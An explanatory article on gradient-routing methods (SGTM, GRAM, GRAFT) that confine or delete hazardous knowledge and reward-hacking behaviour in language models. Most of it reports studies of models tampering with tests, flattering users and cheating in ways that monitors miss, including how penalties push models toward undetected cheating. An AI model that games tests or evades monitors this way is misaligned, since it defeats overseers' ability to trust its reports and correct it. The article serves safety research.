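SGTM's standard settings are poorly suited to giving vetted scientists a fuller version of the model. In the Wikipedia test, the model had an 85% compute penalty on biology even before deletion, so a scientist would have gained little from it. With looser masking, the penalty was 30% before deletion and 88% after, which is somewhat less forgetting than filtering produced.

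Roland and colleagues designed Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM) for this kind of access control. They add one small module per restricted subject to the feed-forward block of every layer. The block's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where *E*₁ is the core block, the other *E*ᵢ are the modules, and *m*ᵢ is 1 if a part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Training depends on the type of text:

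- **Restricted text**, such as virology papers, passes through the core and the virology module. The module always learns from it. The rest of the network learns from it only some of the time, half the time in the main experiment.
- **General text** passes through the core, which always learns from it. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module is also on and learns too, so that the core gets used to working with or without modules.

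After training, the developer can switch each module on or off for each user.

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised or private code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. With the virology module off, GRAM was about as bad at virology as a model trained without the virology papers, even though its core had learned from half the virology batches. Its performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five versions that the researchers compared, while GRAM needed one.

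The final paper measures performance by compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. An earlier conference abstract by Roland and colleagues, which calls the method GR-MoE, reports "30% compute efficiency on forget capabilities". By the final paper's definition, this would mean that the model with its modules removed predicted restricted text as well as an ordinary model did 30% of the way through training. Loss falls fastest early in training, so this is less forgetting than the figure suggests. The final paper's abstract omits the figure.

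The earlier version covered models from 48 million to 2 billion parameters, and the final paper covers 50 million to 5 billion. At every size, GRAM stayed close to filtering, and larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. This is encouraging for the method but less so for safety because, as Roland and colleagues point out, the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms. Someone trying to make a weapon cares about that absolute ability. The researchers also trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes, and the results at 5 billion parameters are harder to trust because they include an odd one, which the researchers attribute to their settings.

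GRAM resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, whereas MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, lost most of its effect. But the simulated attacker had only about 0.5 million tokens of restricted text. O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as much in *Deep Ignorance*, and GRAM has not yet been tested against an attack on that scale.

A developer can use filtering to offer several versions of a model without training each from scratch. They can train one filtered model and then teach it each restricted subject through LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. With complete labels, this worked about as well as GRAM. This option, which Nardo's calculation leaves out, weakens the argument that filtering needs a separate full training run for every version.

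With all four modules on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, while combining LoRA add-ons made the model worse at every subject. Four modules can therefore give 16 versions of the model, one for each combination of modules switched on. GRAM also did better when the researchers removed half the labels. With the relevant modules deleted, its compute ratio on the restricted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA, so it had lost much more of its ability in those subjects.

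With GRAM, a company could serve vetted and ordinary users with one model instead of two. A jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) could not bring back knowledge stored in a module that is off. The company would still have to decide whom to trust and protect the full weights from theft. Nobody knows yet whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied GRAM to its production models.

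GRAM and SGTM both require training a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (October 2026), Jin, Ma and colleagues report moving hazardous knowledge within finished mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward blocks called experts. They added new experts, used gradient masking to concentrate the knowledge there, and then deleted those experts. This cut one 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a hazardous-biology test by 48.4 percentage points and changed its general score by less than 3 points. The removal largely survived 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, but they fine-tuned the model with the removable experts attached, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an outsider fine-tuned the released model.

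## Routing compared with penalising bad behaviour

The methods above remove what a model learns from text that people wrote. A model can also learn unwanted behaviour from its own attempts at a task during reinforcement learning. A reward function scores each of many attempts, and the software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning after the initial training on text, for example to make models better at programming.

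The reward only roughly measures what the developer wants. A model might get the same score for writing a good program that passes its tests as for tampering with the tests. Scoring well without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, cite research suggesting that reward hacking can spread to deception and sabotage. After a set of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

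### How a penalty can backfire

Developers can penalise cheating by subtracting reward whenever a monitor, an automatic check, flags it. Every monitor misses some cheating, however, and the missed kind remains one of the most highly rewarded things the model can do.

Suppose the model makes ten attempts at a task. A pass earns a reward of 1, and a flagged attempt gets a penalty of 2. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the push towards repeating an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of all ten attempts.

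| Attempts | Reward | Push | Reward with penalty | Push with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 honest failures | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 1 honest success | 1 | +0.4 | 1 | +1.2 |
| 4 flagged cheats | 1 | +0.4 | −1 | −0.8 |
| 1 missed cheat | 1 | +0.4 | 1 | +1.2 |

The penalty triples the push towards both the missed cheat and honest success, so the outcome depends on which the model can repeat more easily. On a hard task, an honest approach that worked once may fail the next time, whereas a cheat tends to keep working. If the model settles on the missed cheat, the flags stop and the model looks well behaved to the developer.

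Routing leaves the rewards unchanged and uses the monitor only to decide which parameters learn from an attempt. Cheats that the monitor flags earn the same reward as cheats it misses, so the model gains nothing by switching to the ones it misses. Cloud and colleagues made this argument in 2024 as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people or training algorithms optimise for it.

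### Diamonds and ghosts

Cloud and colleagues tested the argument in a simulated 5 × 5 grid, where one square held a diamond and another held a ghost. An agent had up to 32 steps to reach either one. The researchers wanted it to go to the diamond, but the training software could tell which one it had reached only if that square was under oversight. At the start of each episode, the software put each of the two squares under oversight with a fixed probability, and the agent could see which ones were. No reward function could fully specify the right behaviour, because the reward for reaching a square that was not under oversight couldn't depend on what was there.

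The agent's network had a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixed their outputs for each state *s* of the grid:

$$\Gamma(s)\,E_{\text{diamond}}(s) + (1-\Gamma(s))\,E_{\text{ghost}}(s).$$

Reaching either square earned a reward of 1. When the agent reached a square under oversight, only the matching expert learned from the episode, and the gate learned to favour that expert. In all other episodes the whole network learned as usual. After training, the researchers set Γ to 1 everywhere, which removed the ghost expert.

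The experiment compared gradient routing with a penalty for reaching watched ghosts and with filtering, which trained only on episodes with a known outcome. The penalised agent learned to avoid watched ghosts and to visit unwatched ones that were closer than the diamond. The agent trained with filtering failed to learn the best route to the diamond when oversight was below 40%, however long it trained.

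With 5% of squares overseen, the diamond expert did about as well as the other methods did with 30%. This comparison understates the diamond expert's advantage, because most of the other methods' improvement at higher levels of oversight came from encountering more overseen squares in the test. They behaved little better on squares that weren't overseen.

The routed agent still walked onto the ghost when the ghost was on the shortest path to the diamond, though it almost never headed for the ghost alone. At 10% oversight, an idealised form of filtering with access to every outcome learned more slowly than the routed agent but eventually scored higher.

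Cloud and colleagues called the setting "simplistic" and "narrow", and doubted that the remaining network would always behave coherently after a deletion. They explained this problem by distinguishing capabilities from dispositions. Where capabilities are entangled, as in security research and criminal hacking, the disposition to use them for harm should be easier to confine to one region than the capabilities themselves. But once that region is deleted, the rest of the network has to handle situations it never handled alone. The developer can't simply retrain it on the same tasks, because that might teach the bad disposition again.

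### GRAFT

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, brought the idea to language models. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), starts from a finished model, so it doesn't require training one from scratch. It works as follows:

1. Freeze the model's parameters. Add two small groups of new neurons, the retain adapter and the forget adapter, to every layer.
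2. Let the model attempt tasks with both adapters switched on. The reward function scores every attempt, and the monitor flags some of them.
3. Update both adapters on unflagged attempts. On flagged attempts, update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
4. For a small share of the training, switch off the forget adapter and train the retain adapter alone, ideally on tasks that offer no way to cheat. These "anchor" updates keep it able to work by itself.
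5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

The doubling keeps the monitor from acting as a penalty. An unflagged attempt changes two adapters of equal size and a flagged attempt changes only one, so without the doubling the model would learn flagged behaviour about half as strongly as unflagged behaviour. It would then shift towards behaviour the monitor misses, though more slowly than under an explicit penalty.

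The group average needs a correction as well. In the example above, the retain adapter learns only from the six unflagged attempts, four with a push of −0.6 and two with +0.4. These add up to −1.6, so on balance training would push the adapter away from the behaviour in those attempts. Ward and colleagues therefore average over unflagged attempts only, which gives 1/3 in the example and makes the six pushes add up to zero.

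The researchers also found that routing worked less well with LoRA, the more common kind of adapter. Two LoRA add-ons change the same weight matrix *W*, giving *W* + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each Δ could be any matrix, the gradients for Δ₁ and Δ₂ would be identical on every unflagged attempt, so both add-ons would learn the same things from those attempts. Real LoRA matrices are more restricted, but the researchers expect a weaker version of the same effect. Separate groups of neurons avoid it because each group computes its own intermediate values.

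### Arithmetic puzzles with a loophole

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In each puzzle, the model had to combine a few numbers to reach a target number and write the answer as code. It could also edit the test that graded the code, and the monitor detected only some forms of tampering. The anchor tasks were ordinary programming problems.

With a penalty, the model learned to solve more puzzles but cheated undetected on about 26% of attempts. GRAFT reduced all cheating to 1.6%, from 4.7% in the starting model. The share of puzzles it could solve honestly rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. That is a gain of 19 points, although the paper's text gives about 16. A control with the same two adapters but no routing cheated on about 22% of attempts after the deletion, so most of the benefit came from routing.

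Ward and colleagues also asked which model a developer would choose without knowing about the undetected cheating. They ranked the models other than GRAFT's by reward minus twice the rate of *detected* cheating. A penalised model ranked first, but it actually cheated on 28% of attempts.

Before the deletion, GRAFT's model cheated freely, but in ways the monitor could detect. It also cheated more on other programming tasks. On one set of problems it cheated 39.6% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the starting model, and deleting the forget adapter reduced the rate to 9.9%. The deletion therefore removed some cheating on tasks the model had not been trained on. However, a model trained only on the anchor tasks solved more of these other problems than GRAFT's model did, and cheated no more than the starting model. A developer who has plenty of clean tasks that are similar enough to the real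 work may not need GRAFT.

GRAFT also lost its lead when only half the prompts allowed cheating. All the methods then reached about the same solve rate, because the model could keep practising honest solutions on the other half. Inoculation prompting, a much simpler method, matched GRAFT on cheating too. It tells the model during training that it should or may cheat, then drops the instruction afterwards, in the hope that the model will have associated cheating with the instruction.

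### Six toy tasks

Ward and colleagues repeated the comparison with a 135-million-parameter model on six simple tasks, including adding numbers, sorting lists and answering questions about cities. On some prompts, an unwanted habit, such as adding flattery to the answer, earned extra reward, and a simple rule detected only some versions of the habit.

Penalties and filtering nearly eliminated the cheating that the monitor could detect, but the models kept cheating at high rates in ways it could not. GRAFT reduced total cheating more than any other method and still improved on the starting model's performance. When the researchers made the monitor miss up to 90% of the cheating it could recognise, models trained with GRAFT still cheated less than the penalised models, though they often did worse at the task.

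These tasks favour GRAFT by design. The researchers tuned them so that an unrestrained model would mostly cheat in detectable ways and so that penalties would fail. They didn't use GRAFT's results in this tuning, but its success depended on which kind of cheating was detectable. When they swapped the detectable and undetectable versions in the addition task, GRAFT's model cheated about 60% of the time. The results show that GRAFT can work where penalties fail, but not how often a real developer would face that situation.

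### Learning from recorded cheating

In the largest test, Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B by imitation instead of reinforcement learning, using recordings of stronger models carrying out long programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and the researchers labelled a random 20% of those. Only the forget adapter learned from the labelled recordings. The anchor updates used a random 1% of the unlabelled recordings, without excluding those that contained cheating.

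Each model was then given 99 new tasks with exploitable grading and told to look for a way to cheat. GRAFT's model didn't cheat on any of them. The untrained model cheated on about 30%, as did a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings. The model trained without routing cheated on about 80%. GRAFT's model also solved as many tasks honestly as the model trained on perfectly filtered recordings.

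That is a large effect, even though zero in 99 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The researchers note that a model that won't look for loopholes when told to is ignoring its user, so the effect isn't entirely welcome. Without the instruction to cheat, the case for GRAFT was weaker. Most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, including GRAFT without routing, which also solved more tasks honestly. The researchers trained only one model per method and, as in the SGTM experiments, the gaps in the labels were random, which a real monitor's would not be.

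### Why the undetected cheating disappears

The retain adapter does learn from undetected cheating, because the monitor never flags it. Ward and colleagues propose three reasons why it may learn so little:

- **Less exploration.** A model that already gets full marks by cheating in a detectable way has little to gain from discovering another way. In the arithmetic test, the undetectable kinds never emerged.
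- **Inoculation.** The forget adapter may make undetected cheating more likely as well. The model as a whole then needs less correction to imitate such an attempt, so the retain adapter changes less.
- **Absorption.** Undetected attempts may mostly strengthen cheating features that the forget adapter already has.

Reduced exploration can't explain the results of the test on recordings, where the examples were fixed in advance, or of the toy tasks in which the model kept cheating undetectably throughout training. Inoculation probably isn't the whole explanation either, because in the test on recordings GRAFT beat a method that first trained a forget adapter on the labelled cheating and then froze it while the retain adapter learned from the rest. If having a ready-made cheating adapter were all that mattered, the two methods should have done equally well.

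Absorption is the remaining explanation, but the researchers describe their evidence for it as weak. In exploratory experiments on toy tasks, the sizes of the updates didn't differ clearly between the two adapters, whereas in SGTM they had differed clearly between the forget and retain parameters. GRAFT's success therefore adds little support to the absorption hypothesis, and without a known explanation, that success is harder to rely on in a new setting.

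### When GRAFT fails and a penalty may be better

GRAFT often performed worse at the intended task than a penalty did. One likely reason is that honest attempts update both adapters, so some useful skill ends up in the forget adapter and is lost when that adapter is deleted. On four variants of the other programming tasks, the model hardly cheated even before the deletion, yet deleting the forget adapter still lowered its performance by 3 to 7 points. Anchor updates can limit this loss. They made no significant difference in the arithmetic test, but without them performance fell almost to zero on two of the toy tasks and below the starting model's on another.

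A more basic failure occurs when the model starts cheating on every attempt, because the retain adapter then has no honest solutions to learn from. This happened in a version of the sorting task where the model couldn't tell which prompts rewarded cheating. A penalty did slightly better there because it made honest attempts worthwhile again. GRAFT can also fail to remove cheating that has little in common with the kind the monitor catches, since what the forget adapter learns from one kind may not apply to the other.

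Penalties can work better than these comparisons suggest. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested them on a model with 4 billion parameters. Some of their monitors were language models acting as judges, and others were probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's activations. Simple penalties often failed, even with monitors that had been highly accurate before training. In one set of runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same attempts, so adding a second judge might not have helped much.

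Weak penalties did nothing to stop the cheating, while the strongest penalty left many models giving only wrong answers. But more capable judges tended to work better during training, even among judges that had looked equally accurate beforehand. Cheating was also less common on easier problems, as the ten-attempt example would suggest. Without any monitor, every run on the hardest problems ended in cheating, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest.

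Wong and colleagues then combined a more capable judge, a lower threshold for flagging and easier problems. In a medical chat task, the model could gain reward by agreeing with a user's wrong diagnosis. The combination returned this behaviour to its level before training without reducing performance. In a biography task, it stopped the model from inventing details for extra reward, which the simple judge had not done. Probes worked in the medical task but barely helped with the biographies. The same three researchers reported in an earlier workshop paper, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, that their best methods kept performance high without a significant rise in reward hacking.

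A penalty is therefore a reasonable choice when the monitor is hard to evade and the model can succeed honestly. Routing is more useful when the monitor has blind spots that the model is likely to find. Ward and colleagues note that a developer can also combine the two, using some monitors for penalties and others for routing. In reinforcement learning, they tested GRAFT only with simple rules as monitors, never with a language model as judge. Wong and colleagues didn't test routing. A capable judge would make a penalty safer, but under routing it would also send more of the cheating to the forget adapter, and neither study shows which method would gain more.
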